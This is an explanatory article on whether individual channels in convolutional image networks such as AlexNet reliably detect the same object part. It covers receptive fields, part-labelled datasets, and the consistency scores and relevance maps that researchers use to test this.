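# Does a single channel in a convolutional network detect the same object part in every image?

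## What is a channel, and what would it mean for one to detect a part?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that classifies images by passing each one through a sequence of layers, each of which applies many small learned filters to the output of the layer before it. These networks became the standard tool for recognising objects in photographs after 2012, when AlexNet, a network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the yearly contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In training, the network receives photographs labelled with category names but not with parts such as wheels or heads, and an algorithm adjusts the filters until the predicted names match the given ones. Yet many researchers examining trained networks have reported that single filters in the middle layers respond to wheels, heads or legs.

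If one filter found the head in every photograph of a dog, researchers could use such filters to locate an object's parts without labelling any, and to explain a classification by identifying the parts that led to it. Experiments can test whether any filter does this, but the answer depends a good deal on what "finds the head" means.

### From a photograph to a stack of maps

Take a photograph of a dog, 224 pixels on each side, and follow it to the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet. By then four earlier layers have turned the photograph into a stack of 384 grids of numbers, each 13 by 13. The fifth layer has 256 filters. Each filter is a block of weights three positions wide, three high and as deep as the stack beneath it, which makes 3 × 3 × 384 = 3,456 weights. (The original AlexNet ran on two graphics processors and left out some of these connections.)

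The network places a filter over one position of the stack, multiplies each weight by the number under it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Repeating this at all 169 positions gives a new 13 by 13 grid of numbers, called the filter's *activation map*. A high value means that the pattern at that position matched the filter's weights well. With 256 filters, the layer produces 256 maps, or 43,264 numbers, for one image of a dog.

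A *channel* is one of these filters together with the map it produces. The filter's weights stay the same for every photograph, but the map changes. Papers also call a channel a filter, unit or neuron.

Suppose the dog's head is near the top left of the photograph, and one channel's map has high values near the top left and zeros elsewhere. Each of those high values depends on far more of the photograph than the head, so we can't conclude from this map alone that the channel responds to heads.

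### How much of the photograph one value depends on

The *receptive field* of a value in an activation map is the region of the input image that can influence it. Its width follows from the widths of the filters and the steps in which they move. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

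r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and the s terms are the steps of the layers below it. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. The next layer, a pooling layer, keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window and moves in steps of 2, which widens the field to 19 pixels. The second convolution, 5 wide, widens it to 51, and another pooling layer widens it to 67. One step in the map now corresponds to 16 pixels in the photograph, so each of the three remaining convolutions, all 3 wide, adds 32 pixels, bringing the field to 99, 131 and finally 163. A single value in the fifth convolutional layer can therefore depend on a square 163 pixels wide, a little over half the area of the photograph. If the whole dog is in the frame, its head may be 50 or 60 pixels across.

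Later networks have much larger receptive fields. By the end of its convolutional layers, ResNet-50 (2015) has a receptive field of 483 pixels. The 152-layer version reaches 1,507 pixels, several times the width of these networks' usual input images.

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually affect the output more than pixels near the edge, because they can reach it along more paths through the layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved under simplifying assumptions that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. They also showed that the width of the region that matters grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*,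 had already measured this region by taking the images that most strongly activated a channel, making about 5,000 copies of each with a small patch covered in a different place, and recording how much the activation changed. In a network with AlexNet's design, the measured field after the last pooling layer averaged about 70 pixels across, compared with 195 in theory.

Seventy pixels can still cover a head, a collar and some of the background, so a high value at one position could come from the head, an ear, or the edge where fur meets grass.

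### What counts as a part

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) defines *semantic parts* as regions of an object that people can interpret, such as a wheel or a leg. A part detector is then a channel that responds where a given part is and nowhere else.

People do not fully agree on where parts end. He, Yang and colleagues (2021) had annotators outline animal parts by hand for *PartImageNet*, and could not write a rule for the boundary between head and body that kept everyone consistent. Zhou and colleagues had earlier raised a more basic concern, that the pieces most useful for recognising an object need not be the ones with names. Mouth, eyes and nose are functional parts of a face, but a network might do just as well by dividing the face differently. A channel could respond every time to the corner where a dog's ear joins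 its forehead and still fail a test that lists only ears and heads.

### Three claims in one sentence

"This channel detects heads" can mean that the channel responds to most heads (coverage, called recall in object detection) or that it responds to little else (exclusivity, or precision). It can also mean that in every photograph of a dog, the channel responds most strongly to the head (consistency). Checking consistency means finding where the channel responds most strongly in each image and noting which part is there.

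The claims come apart easily. Imagine 100 photographs of dogs with one visible head in each, and three channels with the following (invented) records.

| Channel | Heads it responds to | Responses to other things | Photographs with its strongest response on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 90 | 210 | 85 |
| 58 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 203 | 90 | 90 | 45 |

Channel 17 has high coverage but poor exclusivity. Only 90 of its 300 responses, or 30 per cent, fall on heads, and the rest fall on paws, tennis balls and tree bark. But its responses to bark are weak, and its peak lands on the head in 85 photographs, so keeping only the peak would make it a decent head finder. Channel 58 responds only to heads, but it misses the head in four photographs out of five, perhaps because it responds only to spaniels facing the camera. Channel 203 does not keep to one part, since it responds to 90 heads and 90 legs.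 Its exclusivity, 50 per cent, is better than channel 17's, but its peak lands on a leg more often than on a head.

A channel can also be consistent within one class of object but not across classes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats, judging by its ten strongest responses in each class. Someone who worked only with cars would be right, on that evidence, to call it a wheel channel. Over all classes it is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Other channels in the same layer respond to wheels on both cars and bicycles. The claim at issue here concerns a single class, so evidence that a channel detects different parts in different classes does not settle it.

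### Where the belief came from

Much of the early evidence was visual. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network similar to AlexNet and collected the nine strongest activations in a set of test photographs for each of a random sample of channels. For each activation, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the layer's operations in reverse, down to the pixels. The resulting image shows the structure that produced the activation. The top nine activations came from dog faces for one fourth-layer channel and from birds' legs for another, while channels in the fifth layer tended towards whole objects, such as dogs and keyboards. The photographs alone can be misleading. The nine image patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding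 to the grass behind the objects.

Zeiler and Fergus also ran a small test of whether the network matches the same part across images. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the left eye in each, and compared the resulting changes in the fifth layer's output across the dogs. They then did the same for the right eye, the nose and random patches. Their measure of disagreement was 0.067 and 0.069 for the eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random patches. Hiding the same part therefore changes the layer in a more similar way across dogs than hiding random patches. However, the measure pools all the layer's channels, so it would be low even if no single channel responded to eyes alone.

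*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) is often cited alongside Zeiler and Fergus as a source of the belief, which is a little odd. The paper maps which pixels most affect the network's score for a whole class, and generates artificial images that raise that score. If the map is bright over a dog's head, the head matters to the score for that class, but that doesn't show that any one channel in the middle of the network detects the head.

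The study by Zhou and colleagues was more systematic. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and one on scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each channel they showed paid workers the 60 images that activated it most, with the active region cut out. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. In about 60 per cent of the channels in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme. The ImageNet network had more channels for object parts than the scene network, most of them around the fourth layer. Of the 256 channels at the end of its convolutional layers, 15 responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. (A later study of a deeper scene network, *Understanding the Role of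 Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), also found the widest range of parts slightly before the end, two layers below the last convolution.)

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues label channels automatically. They treat part detectors in object classifiers as an already established observation, and their opening figure shows a channel that detects bicycle wheels. They note that one channel may match several concepts and that their analysis keeps only the best match.

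Most of this evidence comes from each channel's strongest responses. If a channel's 60 strongest images all show dog heads, that is good evidence that its very strongest responses are exclusive to dog heads. It doesn't show how many other dog heads the channel misses, or what the channel does at moderate activations, where most of its responses lie. A channel can look perfect in its top images and still have low coverage. Zhou and colleagues' scene network, for example, had six channels for lamps, each for a particular type of lamp. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blamed the belief that channels detect parts on "casual visual inspection of few images". They tested combinations of AlexNet channels on 105 kinds of part, and 71 kinds passed on coverage, but only 34 passed once false alarms were counted.

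### Photographs with labelled parts

Checking a channel on more than its top few images requires photographs in which people have marked the parts, and collections of these are expensive. Five such collections are relevant to the tests.

*Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) introduced PASCAL-Part, which adds pixel-by-pixel outlines of parts to PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard collection of photographs of 20 everyday classes. CUB-200-2011, the Caltech birds dataset, has 11,788 photographs of 200 categories of bird, with 15 part locations for each photograph. *Beyond PASCAL* (Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese) presents PASCAL3D+, which covers 12 rigid PASCAL classes, such as cars, with three-dimensional annotations and keypoints, which are single marked points on the object. PartImageNet (He and colleagues) outlines parts in about 24,000 ImageNet photographs of 158 classes, most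 of them animals. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor, PartImageNet++, which outlines 406,364 parts in 100 photographs for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

The choice of dataset can determine what a channel seems to detect. PartImageNet has no label for horns and includes them in the head, whereas the newer dataset from Li and colleagues labels the ram's horns separately. A channel that responded only to rams' horns would be a partial head detector under PartImageNet's labels and a horn detector under the newer ones.

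## How is a channel's consistency measured from its activation maps?

People mark parts as outlines or points, whereas a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer produces 169 numbers for each photograph. To compare the two, a researcher has to decide which numbers count as a response and how closely a response has to match the part. Researchers have made these decisions in several ways, and the same channel can score well by one method and badly by another.

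### Peaks as detections

One method comes from object detection. The researcher treats every peak in the channel's maps as a claim that the part is at that position, sorts the peaks from all the photographs by activation, strongest first, and checks each one against the labels. The precision at a given rank is the share of peaks down to that rank that are correct. *Average precision* (AP) is the sum of the precisions at the ranks of the correct peaks, divided by N, the number of labelled parts:

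AP = (1/N) × Σ precision(r), over the ranks r of the correct peaks

Suppose the photographs contain four heads and a channel produces six peaks, of which the first, second and fourth are on heads. The precisions at those ranks are 1, 1 and 3/4, so AP is 2.75 / 4 = 0.69. The head that the channel missed adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N.

False alarms lower AP only if they rank above correct peaks. Channel 17 in the invented example above responded to 90 of 100 heads and to 210 other things. Its AP would be close to 0.90 if nearly all its responses to heads were stronger than its responses to other things, but about 0.27 if the responses were ranked in random order.

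AP is an awkward measure of consistency because it ranks peaks across photographs. Suppose a channel responds most strongly to the head in every photograph of a dog, but responds twice as strongly in bright photographs as in dim ones. Its weaker peaks on paws in the bright photographs can then outrank its peaks on heads in the dim ones, which lowers AP even though the strongest peak is always on the head. A peak also has a position but no size, so the researcher must choose how near to a part it has to be to count as a detection. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used AP to test AlexNet's channels on PASCAL-Part.

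### Overlap with the outline of a part

If the photographs come with outlines of the parts, a researcher can compare the whole area of the response with the area of the part. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. If a channel's response covers 40 cells of a grid, the head covers 60, and they share 25, then the IoU is 25 / (40 + 60 − 25) = 25/75, or about 0.33.

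An activation map has no outline of its own, so this method needs a threshold. Bau and colleagues, in Network Dissection, collect a channel's activations at every position in every photograph and set the threshold T so that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed it. In AlexNet's fifth layer, that leaves an average of 0.85 positions per photograph. They then enlarge each map to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring values, and keep the region M where the enlarged map reaches T. For a channel k and a concept c with labelled region L, the score pools all the photographs x:

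IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums include only photographs with at least one label of the same type as c, so the score for a part leaves out photographs with no part labels. If the score exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the channel a detector for concept c.

That cut-off is very low for a part. If the response covers 40 cells and the head covers 60, an overlap of four cells gives an IoU of 4/96, which passes. Those four cells might be only the edge of the chin, with the rest of the response on the collar below. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, raised the cut-off to 0.2, arguing that Bau and colleagues had also been testing for colours and textures, and that parts need a stricter criterion. In the same example, the response would then have to overlap the head by at least 17 cells.

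They made another change that probably matters more. Instead of pooling the photographs, they computed the IoU separately in each one and counted how often it passed:

P(f, k) = the share of photographs containing part k in which channel f has an IoU with k above 0.2

A channel's overall score is its highest P over all the parts. To see how P differs from pooled IoU, suppose ten photographs each contain one head of 60 cells, and a channel covers one head perfectly but responds to nothing in the other nine photographs. The pooled IoU is 60/600, or 0.10, so the channel passes as a head detector under Network Dissection's rule. Its P is also 0.10, but this value correctly indicates that the channel found the head in one photograph out of ten.

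Even 0.2 is a fairly loose match, and Zhang and colleagues had a reason to keep it loose. In a later version of the work, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that training doesn't tie a channel to a named part. A channel might respond to the head and neck together, or to the place where the torso meets the tail, in every photograph and still have a modest IoU with any single labelled part.

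Differences in size also lower the IoU. The IoU of two regions cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, so a channel that responds only to a dog's nose will have a low IoU with the head, however reliably it detects the nose. Network Dissection's threshold makes this worse for large parts because it gives every channel roughly the same total area. If heads filled 2 per cent of the photographs and a channel's responses filled 0.5 per cent, the IoU would be at most 0.25, even if every response fell inside a head. The size of a response is also partly a guess. In ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues drew a disc around each high activation to turn it into a region of the photograph, and they acknowledge that the available methods give only an approximate scale.

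A single IoU cut-off is more lenient for large parts than for small ones, because the IoU a channel would reach by chance depends on the areas of the part and the response. Suppose the torso fills 40 per cent of a closely cropped photograph of a cow and a channel's response fills 20 per cent. If the response fell at random, the two would overlap on about 8 per cent of the photograph and together cover 52 per cent, for an IoU of about 0.15. A cut-off of 0.2 is then not far above chance, and taking the best of four or five parts makes it even easier to pass by chance. For a small part such as an eye, 0.2 would be very hard to reach by chance.

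Bau and colleagues ran a control for the layer as a whole. They replaced the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes with 256 random mixtures of those channels. The mixtures carried the same information but matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts, so an arbitrary set of 256 directions in the layer would not produce as many matches. The control does not establish whether a particular channel with an IoU of 0.05 detects a concept or matches it by chance.

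Human raters also checked the labels by viewing 15 image patches for each channel and judging whether a phrase described most of them. For 194 of the 256 fifth-layer channels, raters had agreed with an earlier human description. Of these channels, raters accepted the human description for 91 per cent when asked again, and the automatic label for 71 per cent. In the fourth layer, the figures were 82 and 59 per cent. Because the patches came from each channel's strongest responses, these ratings validate the names of the labels more than the consistency of the channels.

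### Distance from a landmark

A channel that always responds to the shoulder has found a part, even if the dataset has no label for shoulders. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues therefore use another score, *location instability*, which ignores overlap. They take the position with the highest activation in each photograph and measure its distance to a labelled landmark such as the centre of the head, as a fraction of the photograph's diagonal:

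d = (distance from peak to landmark) / √(width² + height²)

The channel's instability with respect to that landmark is the standard deviation of d across photographs. This value is then averaged over the head, neck and torso for the PASCAL-Part animals, and over the head, back and tail for the Caltech birds.

Suppose that in four photographs the peak is 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.30 of the diagonal away from the head. The mean is 0.15, and the squared differences from it are 0.0025, 0.0009, 0.0049 and 0.0225. Their average is 0.0077, and the instability is the square root of that, about 0.088. Without the last photograph, the instability would be 0.016.

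Adding 0.20 to all four distances puts the peak much further from the head in every photograph, but the standard deviation is still 0.09 because the mean rises by the same amount. A constant offset deliberately has no effect on the score, since the head serves only as a reference point. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a channel that represents the shoulder. The shoulder is some way from the head, but about equally far from it in every photograph, so the channel is responding to the same part each time. A channel for the corner where a dog's ear joins its forehead can also score very well. The score uses only the peak, so it needs no estimate of how large the response is.

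However, a channel's peak can stay the same distance from a landmark without staying on the same part, because the formula drops the direction. A peak just above the head in one photograph and just below it in the next could have the same distance in both. Using three landmarks reduces this problem, because two different points are seldom equally far from all three. A channel that does detect the same part can also seem inconsistent. If one dog stands further from the camera than another, the distance from its head to its shoulder takes up less of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues cropped their photographs to the animal, which removes much of this variation but not the effect of pose. They note in their 2019 paper that nobody could use a snake's head and tail as landmarks, because the distances between its parts change whenever it moves. A channel that followed the middle of the snake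 perfectly would look unstable by this measure.

Not every landmark is visible in every photograph, so for each landmark, Zhang and colleagues use only the 100 photographs in which the channel's peak activation is highest. The channel's instability therefore doesn't depend on where it peaks in photographs where it responds weakly.

Whether an instability score is low depends on what randomly placed peaks would score. On a square photograph with the landmark exactly in the centre, a randomly placed peak would have an instability of about 0.10. If the landmark's position were random too, the figure would be about 0.18. The 0.09 in the worked example is therefore hardly better than chance for a central landmark. Ordinary AlexNet channels averaged between 0.140 and 0.150 on the three datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, which is between the two random figures. These channels may still do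 better than chance, because real landmarks are neither all central nor scattered at random. Testing that would require a baseline calculated from the actual landmark positions, but Zhang and colleagues compare networks with one another instead.

### Labelled points near the peak

Another pair of scores comes from research on part-prototype networks. A prototype is a learned vector that the network compares with the features at every position of an image, producing a map of similarities. The network classifies the image using the highest value in each prototype's map. The designers of these networks intend each prototype to stand for one part, so they also ask whether its map highlights the same part in every image. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed a *consistency score* and a *stability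 score* to answer this question, and either would work on a channel's map without modification.

For each test image, they enlarge the map, draw a box of fixed size around its highest value, and list the labelled points that fall inside. They do this for every test image of the prototype's class. For each part i, this gives a frequency:

a(i) = (number of images with part i inside the box) / (number of test images of the class)

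The prototype counts as consistent if the largest of these frequencies reaches a set threshold. The network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent. For example, if a prototype's box contains the beak in eight of ten photographs of one bird species and the left wing in two, its largest frequency is 0.8, so it counts as consistent at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

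This measure comes closer than AP or pooled IoU to the ordinary meaning of "the same part every time", since every photograph of the class counts equally and the part must stay the same. But the result depends heavily on the size of the box. Many of the 15 labelled points on the Caltech birds are on or around the head, so a generous box near the head will nearly always contain one of them, and a prototype could move from beak to crown and keep its rating. Hidden parts cause the opposite error, because the denominator includes images in which the part isn't visible. A prototype that found the left eye whenever it was visible would reach a frequency of only about 0.5 if half the birds faced the other way.

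A related score avoids the problem of hidden parts by using only images in which the labelled point is visible. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) adapted this purity score from the prototype network PIP-Net for *DisParQ*, which describes a method of learning part-like concepts without part labels. They place a window 32 pixels wide on the peak of a map and count how often each labelled point falls inside, merging the labels for left and right. However, the calculation uses at most the ten images with the highest peaks for each concept, so it covers far less of the concept's behaviour than Huang and colleagues' score.

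The share of consistent prototypes also depends on how many prototypes a network has. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports scores with three prototypes per class and notes that its method's advantage over earlier ones would grow with more prototypes. For a convolutional layer, a similar choice would be whether to include channels that hardly respond to the class.

To measure stability, Huang and colleagues add noise to each image, either random or designed by an algorithm to disturb the prototype's map, and check whether the box still contains exactly the same set of labelled points. The stability score is the share of images in which it does, averaged over prototypes. A prototype can be stable without being consistent if it peaks on the beak in one photograph and the tail in another, and stays on the same part in each when noise is added. A prototype that peaked on empty sky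 before and after the noise would also count as stable, because the box would contain no labelled points either time.

### A different match in each image, or the same one throughout

The scores so far each start from one channel. Much recent work starts from the part instead and looks for the channel or concept that fits it best. With this approach, a small change in the calculation greatly changes what a score means. DisParQ reports two scores that differ mainly by such a change, *locality* and *consistency*. Both come from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which builds a set of named visual concepts on top of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. The concepts in these two papers are not channels of a convolutional network, but each has a map for every image, so the same calculation applies to channels.

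Pardyl and colleagues define the response region as the set of strongest positions that together hold 90 per cent of the map's total activation. They compute an IoU for every concept and every part in every image.

Locality = for each part, take the best IoU over all concepts in each image, then average over images

Consistency = for each part and concept, average the IoU over images, then take the best concept

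Both scores finish with an average over parts. In locality the choice of concept comes before the averaging, so a different concept can match the head in every photograph. In consistency it comes after, so a single concept has to serve for all of them. Here are two invented concepts and their IoU with the head in four photographs:

| Photograph | Concept A | Concept B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
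| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Locality is 0.6 and consistency is 0.3. Some concept detects the head in each photograph, but no single concept detects it in all of them. The consistency average also includes an IoU of zero for each image where the concept is active but the part is absent. If A and B were each active in four more photographs without a head, consistency would drop to 0.15 and locality would stay at 0.6.

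The gap between locality and consistency is large in practice. On PartImageNet, DisParQ's concepts score 36.4 per cent for locality and 16.3 per cent for consistency. PDiscoFormer, an earlier part-discovery network trained with class labels, scores 34.9 per cent for locality but only 2.0 per cent for consistency. Judged by locality alone, the two methods would seem about equally good at finding parts. Locality is the wrong score for testing whether one channel keeps to one part, because it can be high even when the channel does not.

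This form of consistency is stricter than the question requires. PartImageNet has 40 part labels for 158 classes, so many classes share a label. A concept that detected every spaniel's head but no other dog's would score badly, despite being perfectly consistent within its class. The score is also low when several reliable concepts split a part between them. When Pardyl and colleagues enlarged their set of concepts from 1,024 to 8,192, consistency fell by 10.5 percentage points, while foreground purity, the share of the labelled area that belongs to each concept's most common part, rose by 4.1 points. Smaller and more specialised concepts are purer, but each covers less of the part.

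The third score in *CFM*, impurity, measures how widely a concept's activation spreads over different parts. It is the entropy of the activation across the labelled regions, which is zero if all the activation falls on one part and 0.69 if it divides evenly between two. DisParQ's implementation calculates the entropy within each image and then averages the results, so a concept that covered only the head in one photograph and only a leg in the next would have an impurity of zero.

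Scores of this type are hard to compare between papers because they depend on the evaluation setup. Pardyl and colleagues reproduced *CFM*'s locality of 44.3 and consistency of 15.3 using the image crop, grid and full set of concepts from the original evaluation. In their own comparison, they resized the images differently, used a finer grid and kept only the 16 strongest concepts per image. With these settings, the same model's locality fell by almost half to 22.9, and its consistency fell to 12.4.

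### Comparing features instead of labels

All the scores above rely on parts that people have labelled, so they can underrate a concept that matches no labelled part. One concept in *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) responds to the masts of ships, which PartImageNet doesn't label. Another responds to the blaze on a dog's face, the pale stripe between the eyes, which is much smaller than the labelled head. Both look consistent but would score badly on a test of overlap with labelled parts, as would concepts for grass, helmets and the windows of a minivan.

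The alternative, the *C²-score* (short for concept consistency), uses a second network, DINOv2, to measure similarity. DINOv2 is a large image network, trained without labels, that produces a feature vector for each region of an image. Regions that people would call the same part tend to get similar vectors, even in photographs of different objects. Calculating the score takes four steps.

1. For each image I, enlarge DINOv2's grid of features to the size of the image, and subtract the average feature of the whole dataset. Without the subtraction, the enlarged features were somewhat similar even between unrelated images.
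2. Scale the concept's map so that its values add up to 1, and use it to take a weighted average of the features. The result, E(I), is a description of whatever the concept responded to in that image.
3. Compare the descriptions from every pair of different images by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Weight each pair by S, the share of the concept's total activation that came from each image:

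   Consistency = Σ S(I) × S(J) × cos(E(I), E(J)), over all pairs with I ≠ J

4. Average over concepts and subtract the consistency of a random concept, whose map in each image is random.

The last step subtracts a chance baseline, which the other scores lack, and this matters most when the images come from a single class. Over all of ImageNet, the random concept had a consistency of 0.0005, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. Within a single class, it averaged 0.40. Random regions of two dog photographs are often similar because both are likely to contain fur, grass, or part of a dog. A channel with a raw consistency of 0.45 across photographs of one breed would therefore be only 0.05 above chance. The baseline also varied between classes, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a test of one class needs the baseline for that class.

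Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the score with the judgements of 38 volunteers, who had rated how interpretable each concept was from its ten strongest images. For late-layer concepts, the score's ranking correlated positively with every volunteer's ranking, above 0.4 for 33 volunteers and above 0.7 for 20 of them. This is reasonable support for the score, but interpretability differs slightly from consistency, and the volunteers saw only the top images. The score also relies on top images, using the 5 per cent of activating images in which the concept is strongest, with a minimum of ten where the concept has that many.

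The C²-score can also be high for a channel that responds to more than one part, because it measures only whether the response is the same from image to image. Step 2 averages the features under the map, so a channel that responded to both the head and the front legs in every photograph would get nearly the same average each time, and therefore a high score. The score also depends on which parts have similar DINOv2 features. If front and back wheels have nearly the same features, a channel that alternates between them will look consistent, whereas a test with separate labels for the two would detect the alternation.

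An enlarged activation map can be high in one place because of pixels elsewhere in the receptive field. For their own concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead weight the features by how much each pixel contributed to the activation.

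## What do relevance maps show that activation maps do not?

An activation map records only where a channel responded and how strongly. Receptive fields are so wide that a channel can have its highest value over a dog's head when the collar or the grass behind the ear caused the response. Even if the head caused it, the later layers may give the channel no weight in the score for dogs. Researchers work backwards through the network to find out which pixels caused the response and whether it affected the classification.

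Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, is a common way to make relevance maps. It assigns each pixel or channel a share of the network's output score, called its *relevance*.

### Dividing a score among the pixels

Suppose the network's score for "beagle" is 12, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. LRP divides the 12 among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's amount among the units below that, and so on down to the pixels. (A unit here is a single position in one channel's map.) If unit i has the value aᵢ and the weight from i to a higher unit j is wᵢⱼ, then i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ to j. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

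Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Each unit passes down exactly as much as it received, so every layer's relevance adds up to 12.

The trouble with this rule is that positive and negative contributions can be large and nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 4, 2 and −5.9, which gives it a value of 0.1, and suppose its relevance is also 0.1. The basic rule then passes down 4, 2 and −5.9. If a tiny change in the photograph turned the −5.9 into −6.1, the unit would switch off and pass down nothing. The *z+ rule* counts only the positive contributions:

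Rᵢ = Σⱼ (z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise

Under this rule the same unit passes down about 0.07 and 0.03, so it makes little difference when the unit switches off.

In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) compared the rules on VGG-16, a classifier from 2014 with 13 convolutional layers. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, the basic rule's maps changed by a median of 1.5 per cent and the z+ maps by 0.06 per cent. Half of the relevance in the basic maps was negative, and the sign alternated from pixel to pixel. The basic rule also assigned 92 per cent of the score to the network's biases (the constants that each unit adds to its sum), leaving very little for the photograph. The z+ rule assigned 16 per cent to the biases.

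The z+ rule discards all evidence against the class. If a collar lowered the score for "wolf", the z+ map for "wolf" would give the collar no negative relevance.

### One channel at a time

An ordinary relevance map adds together the contributions of all the channels. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes *concept relevance propagation* (CRP), which separates them. CRP propagates a class score back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel there except one to zero, and passes the remaining relevance down to the pixels to produce a *channel relevance map*. Because each step preserves the total, the map's values sum to the channel's contribution to the score, apart from any share that goes to the biases.

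In one example, a photograph of a dog, the ordinary map is brightest around the eye, but a channel for fur contributed more to the "dog" score than a channel for eyes. The fur channel's relevance was spread over much of the animal, while the eye channel's was concentrated on a few pixels and so looked brighter. Anyone comparing two parts therefore has to choose between total relevance and relevance per pixel.

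The backward pass can also start by dividing the channel's own activations instead of a class score. The map then shows which pixels caused the channel's response, whether or not that response contributed to any class score. This serves a similar purpose to Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions, and it locates the cause more precisely than enlarging a coarse activation map, which blurs the location.

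Relevance maps can correct a reasonable guess about what a channel detects. One channel's strongest example images include a bird with stripes on its breast and a vivid red spot on its head. The relevance map lies on the stripes, but someone looking only at the photograph would probably conclude that the channel had found the head, as Achtibat and colleagues say they did.

### Responses that the output does not use

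A channel can respond strongly to an image and contribute nothing to the network's output. Suppose the only unit that receives input from channel A takes A's value, subtracts twice channel B's value, and replaces a negative result with zero. In one photograph A is 5 and B is 4, so the unit gets 5 − 8 = −3 and passes on zero. In another, A is 2 and B is 0, so the unit passes on 2. A has the higher activation in the first photograph but affects the output only in the second.

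Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the average activation and average relevance across all positions in one channel's map in a ResNet layer. The correlation was 0.55 for a single, strongly activating position.

They also examined four channels in a late layer of VGG-16 that all respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the four activation maps are partly similar. But two channels that favour round buttons have positive relevance for "remote control", one that favours keyboard layouts has negative relevance, and the fourth, which matters mainly for typewriter keyboards, has none. On a photograph of a laptop, the pattern is almost the reverse. (These maps use propagation rules that allow negative relevance.) A researcher who looked only at activations might have treated all four channels as the same button detector.

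Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) made a more systematic comparison in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, using four networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them. For each of 100 predictions, they ranked a layer's channels, set their activations to zero one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the output fell. A better ranking should make the output fall faster. Ranking by z+ relevance scored between 19 and 51 per cent higher on this test than the better of two activation rankings, depending on the network.

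This is good evidence that relevance reflects what the networks use better than activation does, since the test depends on the output. It is weaker evidence for LRP in particular, because ranking channels by the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each channel would change the output, beat the z+ rule on both networks that outline objects.

One channel in a detection network responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. In a photograph of several giraffes, the channel's activation map is high on all of them, but its relevance map for one detected giraffe is concentrated on that animal. Dreyer and colleagues used both kinds of map to estimate how much each channel relied on the background, then compared the estimates with how much the channel's relevance changed when they altered the background. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.40 for activation maps, which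 overestimated the use of background, and 0.17 for channel relevance maps. The comparison somewhat favours relevance maps, because the estimates were checked against a change in relevance.

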